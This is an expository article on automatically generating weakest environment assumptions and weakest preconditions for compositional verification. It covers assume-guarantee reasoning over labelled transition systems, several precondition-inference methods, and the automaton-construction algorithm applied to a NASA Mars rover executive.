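# Automatic generation of weakest environment assumptions for compositional verification

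## Components, environments and assume-guarantee proofs

A weakest environment assumption is the least restrictive condition on a component's surroundings under which the component meets a given requirement. Such assumptions are used in compositional verification, where engineers prove a large system correct by proving things about its parts one at a time. A part seldom meets its requirement in every setting, so the proof about it assumes a condition on its surroundings, and a further proof must show that the actual surroundings satisfy that condition. Păsăreanu gives some typical conditions in *Automated Compositional Verification*: callers never close a file before opening it, every thread takes a lock before it touches a shared variable, and a spacecraft begins a docking manoeuvre only after it has jettisoned its launch abort system. For a long time engineers wrote such conditions by hand,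 but algorithms can now generate them.

### Model checking and false alarms

Model checking automatically decides whether a finite model of a system satisfies a property. A program called a model checker explores every state the model can reach, then either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks it. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the completeness of compositional reasoning methods*, trace the technique to Amir Pnueli's 1977 argument for describing correct behaviour in temporal logic, followed by the work of Clarke and Emerson in 1981 and of Queille and Sifakis in 1982.

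The number of states generally grows exponentially with the number of processes running in parallel, as Grumberg and Long explain in *Model Checking and Modular Verification*. This is called the state explosion problem. Ten components with ten states each, for example, can have up to ten billion combined states. Compact symbolic encodings of sets of states help a lot (Grumberg and Long, writing in 1994, mention systems with 10^100 states or more), but many realistic systems were still too big.

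Checking one component at a time avoids building the combined state space. It also helps when the rest of the system is only partly specified or includes an operating system that nobody wants to model. But the component still needs a stand-in for whatever it interacts with. The default is the "most general environment", which may invoke any action of the interface in any order and may refuse any service the component asks for. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, by Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, calls this overly pessimistic. Abadi and Lamport make the more general point in *Open Systems in TLA* (1994) that no system behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment.

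Giannakopoulou and her co-authors illustrate the problem with a component whose threads share a variable with the environment and use a mutex (a lock that only one party can hold at a time) to coordinate access. Suppose every thread inside the component takes the mutex before it touches the variable. Under the most general environment, the model checker still reports a race, because that environment can write to the variable without taking the mutex. If no code in the real system does this, the report is a false alarm. If one of the component's own threads skipped the mutex, the report would point to a real bug, but the engineer cannot easily tell from the checker's output which case it is.

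### Labelled transition systems

To make any of this precise we need a model of a component. The usual one is a labelled transition system (LTS), which has four parts:

- a finite, non-empty set Q of states;
- an alphabet αM of observable actions;
- a transition relation δ ⊆ Q × (αM ∪ {τ}) × Q, where τ stands for an internal step that the environment cannot observe;
- an initial state q0.

*Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) uses a small communication channel as its example, which is also used here. The channel has two components. *Input* accepts data (action *input*), passes it on (*send*), waits for an acknowledgement (*ack*) and starts again. *Output* receives the data (*send*), delivers it (*output*), acknowledges it (*ack*) and starts again. Each component is a loop of three states.

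A trace of an LTS M is a finite sequence of observable actions that M can perform from its initial state, ignoring τ steps. For example, Input has the traces ⟨input⟩ and ⟨input, send⟩. The set of all traces of M is its language, L(M).

Hiding leaves only the actions in a chosen set Σ visible. For an LTS M, M↾Σ is M with every action outside Σ renamed to τ. For a trace t, t↾Σ is t with every action outside Σ deleted.

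Parallel composition, M1 || M2, runs two LTSs side by side. Its states are pairs of states, and it has two rules:

- If an action belongs to both alphabets, the two machines perform it together. If one of them cannot perform it at that moment, the other has to wait.
- If an action belongs to only one alphabet, the machine that owns it moves alone and the other stays put. The same goes for τ.

Shared actions synchronise and the remaining actions interleave. In Input || Output, the shared actions are *send* and *ack*. The composition reaches only four of the nine pairs of states, through the cycle of actions *input*, *send*, *output*, *ack*. Composition can remove behaviour from a component but cannot add any, so deleting the actions outside αM2 from a trace of M1 || M2 always leaves a trace of M2.

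### Safety properties and the error state

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so every violation shows up in a finite trace. Here the property P is a deterministic LTS (no τ steps, and at most one transition per action from each state) whose traces are the acceptable behaviours over its alphabet αP. M satisfies P when, for every trace t of M, hiding the actions outside αP leaves a trace of P, that is, t↾αP ∈ L(P).

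For the channel, the property *Order* requires inputs and outputs to alternate, starting with an input. It has two states. The only transition from state 0 is *input*, which leads to state 1, and the only transition from state 1 is *output*, which leads back to state 0.

To check a property P, the model checker builds its error LTS, P_err, which is P plus an error state π with no outgoing transitions. Wherever a state of P has no transition for an action in αP, P_err adds one from that state to π. In the error LTS for Order, an *output* in state 0 leads to π, and so does an *input* in state 1. The checker then searches for a path to π in M || P_err, which exists exactly when M violates P.

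That search never reaches π for the whole channel, Input || Output, but it does for Input alone. The action *output* is not in Input's alphabet, so with no other component in the composition it can occur at any time. The checker finds the counterexample ⟨output⟩, and also ⟨input, send, output, output⟩, in which one piece of data comes out twice. Both are false alarms, because the real Output component allows neither trace.

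### The triple and the two-premise rule

The remedy is to check Input under an assumption A about its environment, with A written as a safety LTS like any property. The claim to prove is the assume-guarantee triple

⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩

which means that whenever M is part of a system that satisfies A, that system also satisfies P. Spelled out: for every environment E, if E || M satisfies A, then E || M satisfies P.

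Păsăreanu and her co-authors prove that the triple is true if and only if π is unreachable in A || M || P_err, so a single search can check a claim about every possible environment. Suppose first that some trace t reaches π. An environment that can perform only the environment's share of t satisfies A but leads M into a violation, so the triple is false. Conversely, suppose M violates P in some environment that satisfies A. Then A, M and P_err can together follow the violating trace, which ends in π.

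With triples in hand, the simplest compositional proof has two premises:

1. ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩

Conclusion: ⟨true⟩ M1 || M2 ⟨P⟩

Here *true* is the assumption that rules nothing out. Premise 1 involves M1 and the assumption A, but not M2. Premise 2 discharges the assumption by showing that M2, the actual environment, satisfies it. If A is small, both checks explore far fewer states than the combined system has.

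The rule is sound, meaning that its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. By premise 2, every trace of M2 respects A. Composing M2 with M1 adds no behaviour to M2, so M1 || M2 also respects A. Premise 1 then applies with M2 as E, so M1 || M2 satisfies P.

The rule is also complete, meaning that whenever M1 || M2 satisfies P, some assumption A makes both premises true. M2 itself is one such assumption. Premise 2 then becomes the claim that M2 satisfies M2, which is trivially true, and premise 1 becomes the original claim that M1 || M2 satisfies P. This choice of A saves no work, because premise 1 still includes all of M2. A useful assumption has to leave out most of the detail in M2.

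### Too strong and too weak

An assumption A is weaker than another assumption A′ over the same alphabet when L(A′) is a proper subset of L(A), meaning that A allows every trace A′ allows and at least one more. A weaker assumption restricts the environment less, so more environments satisfy it.

Weakening A makes premise 2 easier to satisfy, because A allows M2 more behaviours, and premise 1 harder, because M1 must satisfy the property in more environments. If A is *true*, any M2 satisfies premise 2, but premise 1 becomes the check against the most general environment, with its false alarms. If A instead forbids *send*, *output* and *ack*, premise 1 holds, because Input accepts one piece of data and then waits forever without violating the property. But premise 2 fails, because the real Output component performs those actions.

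There are assumptions in between that work. One of them requires the environment to repeat *send*, *output*, *ack* in strict rotation. Input satisfies Order under this assumption, and Output satisfies the assumption, so the proof goes through. (It is just Output's own behaviour again; the example is too small for abstraction to buy much.)

Premise 2 fails if Output is replaced with a variant that Păsăreanu and her co-authors call Output′, which accepts any number of further *send* actions before it delivers. Output′ has the trace ⟨send, send⟩, which breaks the strict rotation. Yet Input || Output′ still satisfies Order, because Input never sends twice without an acknowledgement in between. The proof fails only because the assumption is stricter than necessary. In general, when M2 violates an assumption that is sufficient but not necessary, the system may be faulty, or the assumption may need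 to be loosened.

### Where the method came from, and what held it back

This style of reasoning dates from the early 1980s. Cliff Jones developed it for programs that run in parallel and can change each other's variables, first in a 1981 Oxford monograph, *Development Methods for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference*, and then in a 1983 article, *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*. Earlier methods, such as that of Owicki and Gries, proved each component of a finished program correct in isolation, then proved that the proofs did not interfere with one another. In the article, Jones objected that this final check comes too late for anyone designing a program step by step, because it can reveal a wrong assumption that other work already depends on. He proposed adding a rely-condition and a guarantee-condition to each specification. The rely-condition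 states what the developer may assume about interference from outside, and the guarantee-condition limits the interference that the program itself may cause. In *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, Misra and Chandy (1981) used a pair of assertions to specify each process in networks where processes communicate only by messages.

Pnueli brought assume-guarantee reasoning into temporal logic in 1984. Grumberg and Long credit him with the triple, in which A and P were temporal formulas and M was a program, and describe the two-premise argument as the typical proof in his approach. They developed a framework in which a model checker could carry out such proofs for finite-state systems, with assumptions written as either formulas or small models. The older names "rely-guarantee" and "assumption-commitment" are still used alongside "assume-guarantee".

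None of this supplied the environment assumption. *Thread-Modular Verification For Shared-Memory Programs*, by Flanagan, Freund and Qadeer, describes a checker that verifies each thread of a multithreaded program separately and relies on the programmer to write the assumption. According to Giannakopoulou and her co-authors, a developer usually checks the component against the most general environment, gets a counterexample that could not happen in the real system, writes an assumption to exclude it, and tries again, often several times. The final assumption has to be strong enough to remove the false alarms and still be true of the rest of the system. Barringer, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, in *Proof Rules for Automated Compositional Verification through Learning*, blame this need for human input for the method's limited practical impact.

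### The weakest assumption

The way out is to ask for the one assumption that is never stricter than it needs to be. Fix a component M1, a safety property P and an interface alphabet Σ, the set of actions over which the assumption speaks. The weakest assumption A_w is a deterministic LTS over Σ such that, for every component M2,

⟨true⟩ M1 || (M2↾Σ) ⟨P⟩ if and only if ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A_w⟩

The hiding on the left ensures that M2 interacts with M1 only through the actions in Σ. When M2 is known, the natural choice for Σ is (αM1 ∪ αP) ∩ αM2, which is {send, output, ack} for the channel.

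The definition implies that A_w is the weakest assumption over Σ that passes premise 1. Substituting A_w for M2 makes the right-hand side trivially true, so the left-hand side holds and A_w passes premise 1. If any other assumption A over Σ passes premise 1, substituting A for M2 makes the left-hand side true, so A satisfies A_w, which means that A_w allows every trace that A allows.

For Input and Order, A_w requires that the environment not output before a *send*, acknowledge before it has output, or output twice before acknowledging, as long as Input can take part in the exchange. If the environment attempts an action that Input refuses at that point, such as a second *send* in a row, the action does not occur and A_w does not restrict what would have followed. Both Output and Output′ satisfy A_w.

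With A_w in premise 2, the system satisfies P if M2 satisfies A_w and, by the other half of the "if and only if", violates P if M2 does not, as Giannakopoulou explains in *Automating Compositional Verification*. The engineer therefore learns something when premise 2 fails, which was not the case with the strict rotation.

Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer introduced this notion in 2002 and proved that a weakest assumption exists for components expressed as LTSs and safety properties, excluding components that violate the property in every environment. They compute it by constructing an automaton; a later approach learns it with the L* algorithm. The definition depends on M1, P and Σ but not on a particular M2, so an engineer can compute A_w before anyone has built or chosen the environment, and can safely reject any candidate that fails it. The 2002 work came out of a NASA project on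 autonomous spacecraft software, where the environment is often unpredictable. For such cases, they also suggest running the assumption as a monitor during the mission to warn when the environment violates it.

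## Weakest preconditions of programs

For programs that run once, from start to finish, the weakest assumption has an earlier counterpart, the weakest precondition. In *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, Dijkstra (1975) defined wp(S, R) as the weakest precondition of a program S for a condition R on its final state. It holds in exactly those starting states from which S is certain to terminate in a state satisfying R. Every condition on the starting state that guarantees this outcome implies wp(S, R). The environment here is whatever ran before S and set up its starting state.

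Tony Hoare's 1969 method used preconditions sufficient to keep a program from producing a wrong result. Dijkstra asked for conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, and gave rules for calculating them from the program text.

### The rules

The calculation starts from R at the end of the program and works backwards, one statement at a time:

- Doing nothing: wp(skip, R) = R.
- Assignment: wp(x := e, R) = R[e/x], which is R with the expression e in place of every x. For x := x + 1 to end with x ≤ 10, the program must start with x + 1 ≤ 10.
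- Sequence: wp(S1; S2, R) = wp(S1, wp(S2, R)).
- Conditional: wp(if b then S1 else S2, R) = (b ⇒ wp(S1, R)) ∧ (¬b ⇒ wp(S2, R)).

Dijkstra's own conditional is more general. It is a list of commands, each with a guard, and the machine may run any one command whose guard is true. The weakest precondition therefore requires that every command with a true guard leads to R. It also requires that at least one guard is true, since otherwise the program aborts.

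Modern verification tools add two statements, with rules that Gurfinkel (2018), in *Verification Condition Generation*, sets out:

- wp(assert p, R) = p ∧ R
- wp(assume p, R) = p ⇒ R

If p is false, "assert p" is an error, while "assume p" drops the run from consideration. No real machine can execute an assume. Dijkstra's calculus has a "Law of the Excluded Miracle", wp(S, false) = false, because no program can terminate in an impossible state, and "assume false" breaks this law. An assume records a condition that something else must guarantee, much like the A in ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩. To check that a program S started under condition A ends in R, a tool can put "assume A" before S and "assert R" after it, then use a theorem prover to determine whether the weakest precondition of the whole is always true.

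### A condition on an input

Here is a program that reads a number from its environment:

```
read y
if y > 0 then x := x + y
assert x ≤ 10
```

Nothing follows the assert, so the calculation starts from *true*, and the assert turns this into x ≤ 10. If y is positive, the assignment turns x ≤ 10 into x + y ≤ 10. Otherwise the program leaves x alone and the condition stays as it is. The conditional rule gives

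(y > 0 ⇒ x + y ≤ 10) ∧ (y ≤ 0 ⇒ x ≤ 10)

or, listing the two cases, (y ≤ 0 and x ≤ 10) or (y > 0 and x + y ≤ 10). If the program starts with x = 7, this reduces to y ≤ 3. That is a condition on the environment's input, and it is the weakest one, because the assertion fails for every y above 3.

We still need a rule for the read statement. Verification tools usually model it as "havoc y", which gives y an arbitrary value. The rule for havoc replaces y with a fresh variable, and the program is correct only if the resulting formula holds for all values of that variable. No starting value of x satisfies this condition, since y might be a million. Havoc therefore models the most general environment and raises the same false alarms. If we instead leave the fresh variable free, the formula becomes an assumption about the environment.

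### The same calculation on a neural network

The program above checks whether x + max(y, 0) is at most 10. The function max(y, 0) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, one of the most common building blocks of neural networks. A ReLU network has no loops and alternates between weighted sums, which are assignments, and ReLUs, which are conditionals. Its weakest precondition for a given output condition is the set of inputs that it maps to outputs satisfying that condition, which researchers call the "preimage".

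The rules therefore apply directly, but every ReLU splits the formula into two cases, so a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n cases. Each case gives a set of linear inequalities that describes a convex polytope (a region with flat sides), and the exact preimage is the union of these polytopes. The number of polytopes quickly becomes unmanageable, so tools approximate the preimage by replacing ReLUs with linear bounds.

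For example, suppose that in the small program x lies between 0 and 10 and y between −10 and 10, a rectangle with area 200. The exact preimage of "output at most 10" covers 150 of this. On the given range, max(y, 0) never exceeds (y + 10)/2, so any input with x + (y + 10)/2 ≤ 10 is certain to give an output of at most 10. These inputs cover an area of 100. The approximation is a sufficient condition with a coverage of two thirds, meaning it contains two thirds of the exact preimage. If we split the rectangle at y = 0, the ReLU is linear on each half and coverage rises to 100%. On larger networks, a tool has to estimate coverage by sampling, and it can keep splitting until the estimate is high enough or time runs out.

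If we replace max(y, 0) with its lower bound, 0, the condition becomes x ≤ 10. Every point in the rectangle satisfies this, including x = 7, y = 10, where the output is 17. An approximation from outside is therefore unsound as an assumption, though it is useful for showing that certain inputs must fail. Here the network is the component and the condition is about its inputs; a later section covers assumptions about the outputs of perception networks.

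### Termination and loops

Dijkstra's weakest precondition requires the program to terminate. The weakest liberal precondition, wlp(S, R), drops this requirement: it holds in the starting states from which S never produces a wrong result, whether or not it terminates. The two are related by

wp(S, R) = wlp(S, R) ∧ wp(S, true)

where wp(S, true) is the condition under which S is certain to terminate. A loop from Gulwani, Srivastava and Venkatesan, in *Program Analysis as Constraint Solving*, shows the difference:

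```
x := 0; y := 0
while x ≤ 100: x := x + i; y := y + j
assert x ≥ y
```

If i is positive, the loop terminates, and the assertion holds exactly when i ≥ j. If i is zero or negative, x never exceeds 100 and the program never reaches the assertion. So the weakest precondition is (i > 0 and i ≥ j), while the weakest liberal precondition is (i ≥ j or i ≤ 0).

The weakest liberal precondition is the right one for safety properties, provided that a failed assertion counts as a wrong result. The ordinary weakest precondition of a controller that runs forever is *false* for every R, even if the controller never violates a safety property. Gurfinkel's rules are also liberal, since his definition restricts only the states that the program reaches.

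Loops also make the calculation more than routine. Dijkstra defined the weakest precondition of a loop through a sequence of conditions. H_0 is the condition that the loop stops at once with R true, and H_k is the condition that it stops with R true after at most k rounds. The weakest precondition is that some H_k holds. Take the loop "while x > 0: x := x − 2" and let R be x = 0. Then H_0 is x = 0, H_1 is x = 0 or x = 2, H_2 adds x = 4, and so on. The weakest precondition is that x is even and not negative. No single H_k is equivalent to this, so somebody has to find it by spotting the pattern in the sequence.

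The weakest precondition is the least fixed point of an equation, the smallest set of states that another round of the calculation leaves unchanged. The weakest liberal precondition is a greatest fixed point. We approximate it by starting with all states and removing those from which the program can go wrong within one round, then within two, and so on. If a tool stops after k rounds, Dijkstra's growing sequence gives a sufficient condition, but the shrinking sequence gives one that is too weak, because a violation may first occur in round k + 1.

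The usual way to avoid the infinite sequence is to find an invariant, a condition that every round of the loop preserves. Dijkstra proved that if an invariant P holds at the start, and each round decreases some integer quantity that cannot drop below zero while the loop continues, then the loop terminates with P true and its guard false. For Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly subtracts the smaller of two positive numbers from the larger, the invariant is that their greatest common divisor has not changed, and the decreasing quantity is their sum. Dijkstra regarded finding the invariant and the decreasing quantity as the inventive part of programming.

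An invariant usually gives a sufficient precondition, which may not be the weakest. Gurfinkel's slides give the example of a program that computes p = n × m. It starts with p = 0 and x = 0, and adds m to p and 1 to x while x < n. With the invariant "p = x × m and x ≤ n", the calculation yields the precondition n ≥ 0. But the program also gives the right answer when n is negative and m is 0, because the loop never runs and p stays at 0. The invariant excludes this case because it requires x ≤ n from the start.

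### Searching for a precondition with a constraint solver

Computing the weakest precondition of a program with loops is undecidable in general. Gulwani and his co-authors therefore look for the weakest precondition that fits a given template, such as a·i + b·j + c ≥ 0 with unknown integers a, b and c. The user chooses the template, or the tool tries larger and larger ones. The loop invariants also get templates. The tool then looks for coefficients that make every step of the correctness proof hold for all values of the program's variables.

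Solvers have difficulty with conditions that must hold "for all values", so the tool removes this requirement using Farkas' lemma. By this lemma, a set of linear inequalities has no rational solution exactly when some non-negative combination of them is a contradiction. The solver can then look for the multipliers in that combination instead of checking infinitely many values. The tool encodes the resulting problem in bits and passes it to a SAT solver, which decides whether a Boolean formula can be true.

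On its own this finds a precondition, but rarely a good one. The first answer was always *false*, which is a valid precondition for any program. Repeated requests for something weaker on the loop above produced i ≥ j + 127, then i ≥ j + 126, and so on. The tool therefore requires each answer to be better than its neighbours, the conditions formed by slightly shifting or tilting one of its boundaries. It solved eight examples this way, in between 0.4 and 80 seconds each.

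Every precondition the method finds comes with a proof that it is sufficient, but whether it is the weakest depends on the template. For the loop above, a template without "or" has two best solutions, i ≥ j and i ≤ 0, neither of which implies the other. The weakest liberal precondition is "i ≥ j or i ≤ 0".

Linear templates cannot always express the exact condition. Gulwani and colleagues also use their method in reverse, to describe all the inputs that make a program fail. When y < 9, one of their programs sets x to 0 and adds y to it while x < n, asserting x < 200 before each addition. Their tool reports that the program fails when n ≥ 200 + y and 0 < y < 9. This is correct, but it leaves out other failing inputs, such as y = 2 and n = 201, for which the assertion fails at x = 200. The exact condition depends on the smallest multiple of y that is at least 200, which a few linear inequalities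 cannot express.

### Generalising from test runs

The constraint approach needs source code that is simple enough to translate. Another option is to run the program on many inputs, note which runs go wrong, and look for a condition that separates the good inputs from the bad. Earlier tools of this kind needed a fixed list of basic conditions to combine. In *Data-Driven Precondition Inference with Learned Features*, Padhi, Sharma and Millstein (2016) removed this limit with PIE, a tool that generates new basic conditions when the existing ones cannot separate good runs from bad. They used it to infer preconditions for OCaml library functions without looking inside them.

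Such a condition fits the tests but may not be a precondition. *A Query-Based Constraint Acquisition Approach for Enhanced Precision in Program Precondition Inference* (Menguy, Bardin and colleagues, 2025) compares several tools on a short C function that takes two arrays, a of length m and b of length n, and finds the first element of a that also occurs in b. The function crashes if it reads from a null pointer, so a must be valid if m > 0, and b must be valid if m and n are both positive. With 1,000 random tests, PIE returned a condition that accepts a null b when n = 1, which makes the function crash if m is positive. With 10,000 tests, PIE found the right condition in 900 seconds, but Daikon, an older tool, did not find it.

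A third tool, by Gehr and colleagues, generates its own tests and also produced a wrong condition. The condition is too strict, rejecting negative values of n when m is positive, although the function can handle them as long as a is valid. This mistake would only exclude some safe calls, whereas PIE's mistake with 1,000 tests would allow a crash.

Menguy and colleagues propose a tool called PreCA, which chooses its tests more carefully. It starts with a list of candidate constraints, runs the function only on inputs whose outcome is sure to eliminate some combinations of them, and stops when no such input remains. On the array function, it found the weakest precondition with 45 tests in 172 seconds. Menguy and colleagues prove that PreCA always finds the weakest precondition if its list of constraints can express it and all the test runs terminate. This is a much better guarantee than random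 testing offers, but a user who cannot see the code cannot be sure that the list is sufficient.

A precondition that a language model writes after reading the code is, like one generalised from tests, a guess until a verifier shows that it is sufficient. Even then, it may be too strong. For code without loops, a solver can check whether the guess is sufficient and whether it is too strong by comparing it with the calculated precondition. For code with loops, proving sufficiency requires an invariant, and proving that the guess is the weakest precondition requires showing that every state it excludes leads to a failure.

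### Unknown procedures

The methods so far look for a condition on the starting state. But much of a real program's environment consists of procedures it calls while running, such as library functions or operating system routines. In *Maximal Specification Synthesis*, Albarghouthi, Dillig and Gurfinkel (2016) look for the weakest assumptions about these procedures that make the program correct. Each assumption is a relation between a procedure's arguments and its results.

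One of their examples calls an unknown procedure `lock` in a loop. The variable l starts at 0, each round sets l to lock(l), and the program asserts l = 1 afterwards. The algorithm begins with the weakest possible specification, which lets `lock` return anything, and uses a verifier to search for a counterexample. The verifier finds a run in which lock(0) returns 0. The weakest specification that excludes this run requires `lock` to return 1 when its argument is 0. The verifier then finds a run with two rounds, in which lock(0) returns 1 and then lock(1) returns 0. The next specification requires `lock` to always return 1, which is enough for the verifier to prove the program correct.

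The step from a counterexample to a specification is called abduction. It finds the weakest extra fact that, together with what is already known, implies the desired conclusion. For a single call, this fact is unique and is calculated as in the input example. The algorithm takes the condition for the run to be correct, requires it to hold for all values of the variables that the procedure does not touch, and leaves the procedure's arguments and results free.

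When a program calls several unknown procedures, a unique weakest solution is no longer guaranteed. Suppose one procedure returns x, another returns y, and the program needs x + y > 1, where x and y are integers. We can require x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1, or x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 0. Neither pair is weaker than the other, and both are what Albarghouthi and colleagues call maximal, meaning that no procedure's specification can be weakened without strengthening another or making the program unsafe.

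Some problems have no maximal solution that one can write down. Suppose the same procedure supplies real numbers x and y, and the program needs y ≠ x + 1. One maximal specification allows the values in (0, 1], (2, 3], and so on in both directions. No finite formula of linear real arithmetic describes this set.

If the algorithm terminates, its specifications are sufficient and maximal. It always terminates when the variables have finitely many possible values, but may not otherwise. The researchers used it to generate specifications for kernel routines that Windows device drivers call. They also had to exclude the trivial specification that a procedure never returns, which makes any program safe. Prabhu, Fedyukovich and colleagues go further in *Specification Synthesis with Constrained Horn Clauses* and require that the program can still reach its assertions.

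### Repeated readings

The same difficulty appears when the program with the input y reads more than once. Let it repeat its three lines forever, starting with x = 7. Each positive reading adds to x, and the program checks x ≤ 10 every time. Working backwards through k rounds gives

7 + max(y1, 0) + max(y2, 0) + … + max(yk, 0) ≤ 10

so the positive readings may sum to at most 3. This is the weakest condition for k rounds, and it is unique. But it is a condition on the whole history of inputs, and the formula gets longer with every round.

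Constraining each reading separately does not work well. For two readings, we could require y1 ≤ 1 and y2 ≤ 2, or y1 ≤ 2 and y2 ≤ 1, with no reason to prefer either. If the same rule must apply to each of any number of readings, the weakest rule is y ≤ 0, because any positive value, repeated often enough, exceeds the limit. But this rule rejects a safe environment that sends a single 3 and then only zeros.

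To state the assumption exactly, we only need to track how much of the allowance of 3 is left after the readings so far. Four states are enough, one each for 3, 2, 1 and 0, and any reading larger than the remaining allowance is a violation. The weakest assumption for this program is therefore a small automaton over sequences of readings.

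## Computing the weakest assumption by automaton construction

The algorithm that Giannakopoulou and colleagues published in 2002 builds an automaton of this kind for any component M and safety property P written as LTSs. It starts from M || P_err, the composition that a model checker searches for the error state π, and turns it into a description of everything the environment must avoid. There are three possible results:

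- M satisfies P in every environment.
- M violates P in every environment.
- M satisfies P in exactly those environments that satisfy an assumption A, which the algorithm returns.

Ordinary model checking under the most general environment reports a violation in the last two cases, because a single bad environment is enough to fail the component.

### The Writer and the mutex

The paper's example is a small version of the race problem from the first section. A thread called *Writer* acquires and releases a lock called *Mutex* with W.acquire and W.release, and the environment uses E.acquire and E.release. Writer has three states: idle, holding the mutex, and inside its critical section, where it updates a shared variable. It enters the critical section with W.enterCS and returns to holding the mutex with W.exitCS.

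The component M is Writer || Mutex. The property P is mutual exclusion, which means Writer and the environment are never in their critical sections at the same time. The alphabet of P is W.enterCS, W.exitCS, E.enterCS and E.exitCS. In P_err, an entry leads to π if either party is already inside, and an exit leads to π if the party exiting is not inside.

The interface alphabet consists of the four actions that start with E. (*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) generalises the definition to a chosen part of the interface; a later section uses this for assumptions about sensor readings.)

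### Step 1: compose, hide and minimise

The algorithm first builds M || P_err, which has eight reachable states in the example, including π. It then renames M's internal actions, which start with W, to τ. The environment can neither see nor control these actions. For instance, once Writer holds the mutex, it can enter its critical section at any time.

Next, the algorithm merges states that look the same from outside, in a way that preserves every trace to π. When the environment is outside its critical section and does not hold the mutex, Writer may be idle, holding the mutex or inside its own critical section. Writer moves between these three situations by τ steps alone, so they become one state. Five states remain, π and the following four:

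| State | Mutex held by the environment? | Environment in its critical section? | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | no | no | E.acquire to 2; E.enterCS to 1 or π; E.exitCS to π |
| 1 | no | yes | E.acquire to 3; E.exitCS to 0; E.enterCS to π; τ to π |
| 2 | yes | no | E.release to 0; E.enterCS to 3; E.exitCS to π |
| 3 | yes | yes | E.release to 1; E.exitCS to 2; E.enterCS to π |

In state 0, E.enterCS leads to π if Writer is already in its critical section, and to state 1 otherwise. The only remaining τ transition, from state 1 to π, represents Writer entering its critical section while the environment is in its own.

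If π is unreachable at this point, no environment can cause a violation, so the algorithm reports that the property holds in every environment.

### Step 2: propagate the error backwards

Any state from which M can reach π by τ steps alone now becomes π, because the environment cannot block those steps and so cannot prevent a violation. In the example, this applies to state 1. The environment might leave before Writer enters, but it cannot guarantee this.

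Both transitions into state 1, E.enterCS in state 0 and E.release in state 3, now lead to π. So it is an error for the environment to enter its critical section without the mutex, or to release the mutex before leaving the section.

The algorithm also removes states from which π is unreachable, because nothing the environment does there can cause harm. The example has none.

If the initial state becomes π, M can violate the property whatever the environment does, so the algorithm reports that the property fails in all environments. This would happen if M contained a second thread that entered the critical section without taking the mutex, and P also ruled out collisions between the two threads, because they could then collide by τ steps alone.

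### Step 3: determinise

The environment can observe actions but not M's state, and the same visible actions may leave M in different states. The algorithm therefore applies the subset construction, a standard method for making an automaton deterministic. Each state of the new automaton is the set of states that M || P_err might be in after a given sequence of visible actions. If any member of a set is π, the whole set becomes π. A trace that might lead to an error thus counts as an error trace, because the environment cannot guarantee that the error will be avoided.

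The mutex example is already deterministic after step 2, but the channel from the first section is not, as Păsăreanu shows in her slides. In the channel example, the component is Input, the property is Order, and the action *input* is hidden. At the start, Input may or may not have accepted a piece of data. Performing *output* at this point violates Order in one case but not in the other. The resulting set contains π, so the assumption forbids the environment from starting with *output*.

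### Step 4: complete, then delete the error state

Some states still have no transition for some actions. In the mutex example, state 0 has none for E.release, and states 2 and 3 have none for E.acquire. Mutex blocks these actions, since nobody can release a lock they do not hold or acquire one they already have.

The algorithm sends each missing transition to a new sink state, θ, which has a transition back to itself for every action. It then deletes π and all transitions into it, which leaves the assumption:

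| State | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | E.acquire to 2; E.release to θ |
| 2 | E.enterCS to 3; E.release to 0; E.acquire to θ |
| 3 | E.exitCS to 2; E.acquire to θ |
| θ | every action, back to θ |

The environment may enter its critical section only while it holds the mutex, and has to leave before it releases the mutex.

The sink state θ lets the assumption allow traces that cannot occur in the composed system. One such trace is ⟨E.release, E.enterCS⟩, in which the environment enters its critical section without ever taking the mutex. In the composed system, Mutex blocks E.release, so the environment never reaches E.enterCS. Without θ, the assumption would reject environments for harmless attempts like this one, and it would not be the weakest. Transitions into any states that step 2 removed as harmless also go to θ.

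### Why the result is the weakest assumption

Giannakopoulou and colleagues prove that for every environment E,

E satisfies A if and only if E || M satisfies P.

The proof relies on the fact that A forbids a sequence of actions exactly when some path to π in M || P_err reduces to that sequence, or to a prefix of it, after we delete all actions outside A's alphabet. Hiding, error propagation and determinisation all preserve this property, and the transitions to θ add no error traces.

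For the direction from left to right, suppose that E satisfies A but E || M violates P. Then some trace t leads to π in E || M || P_err. Keeping only E's actions in t gives a trace of E, and keeping only the actions of M and P gives a trace that leads to π in M || P_err. Restricted to A's alphabet, the two traces are the same sequence, which A forbids. This contradicts our supposition that E satisfies A.

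For the other direction, suppose that E || M satisfies P but E violates A. Then E has a trace t that A forbids, and we can cut t off where it first violates A. By the fact above, M || P_err has a path t′ to π that agrees with t on A's alphabet. The two can differ only in actions that E does not share with M or P, so we can merge them by performing the common actions together and interleaving the rest. The result is a run of E || M that violates P, which is again a contradiction.

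In the mutex example, A forbids the environment from beginning with E.enterCS. This trace matches the path ⟨W.acquire, W.enterCS, E.enterCS⟩ to π, and merging the two gives an actual collision.

### The Mars rover

Giannakopoulou and colleagues added the algorithm to LTSA, a model checker for LTSs, and applied it to the executive of K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA Ames. The executive carries out plans sent by a separate planner. It consists of several threads, including a coordinating thread called Executive and a component called ExecCondChecker, which monitors conditions that must hold while the rover acts. The developers had drawn informal flowcharts of how the threads synchronise, and the researchers translated these into LTSs by hand.

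In both analyses, M was ExecCondChecker together with the mutexes it uses. The first property prohibited race conditions on a variable that ExecCondChecker shares with Executive. The second required that, once Executive has read another shared variable, ExecCondChecker not read it until Executive has cleared it. The developers suspected that the code might violate the second property but could not produce a run that did.

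| Number of states | First property | Second property |
|---|---|---|
| Component composed with the property | 426 | 524 |
| After minimisation | 18 | 9 |
| After error propagation | 10 | 7 |
| Final assumption, including the sink state | 12 | 7 |

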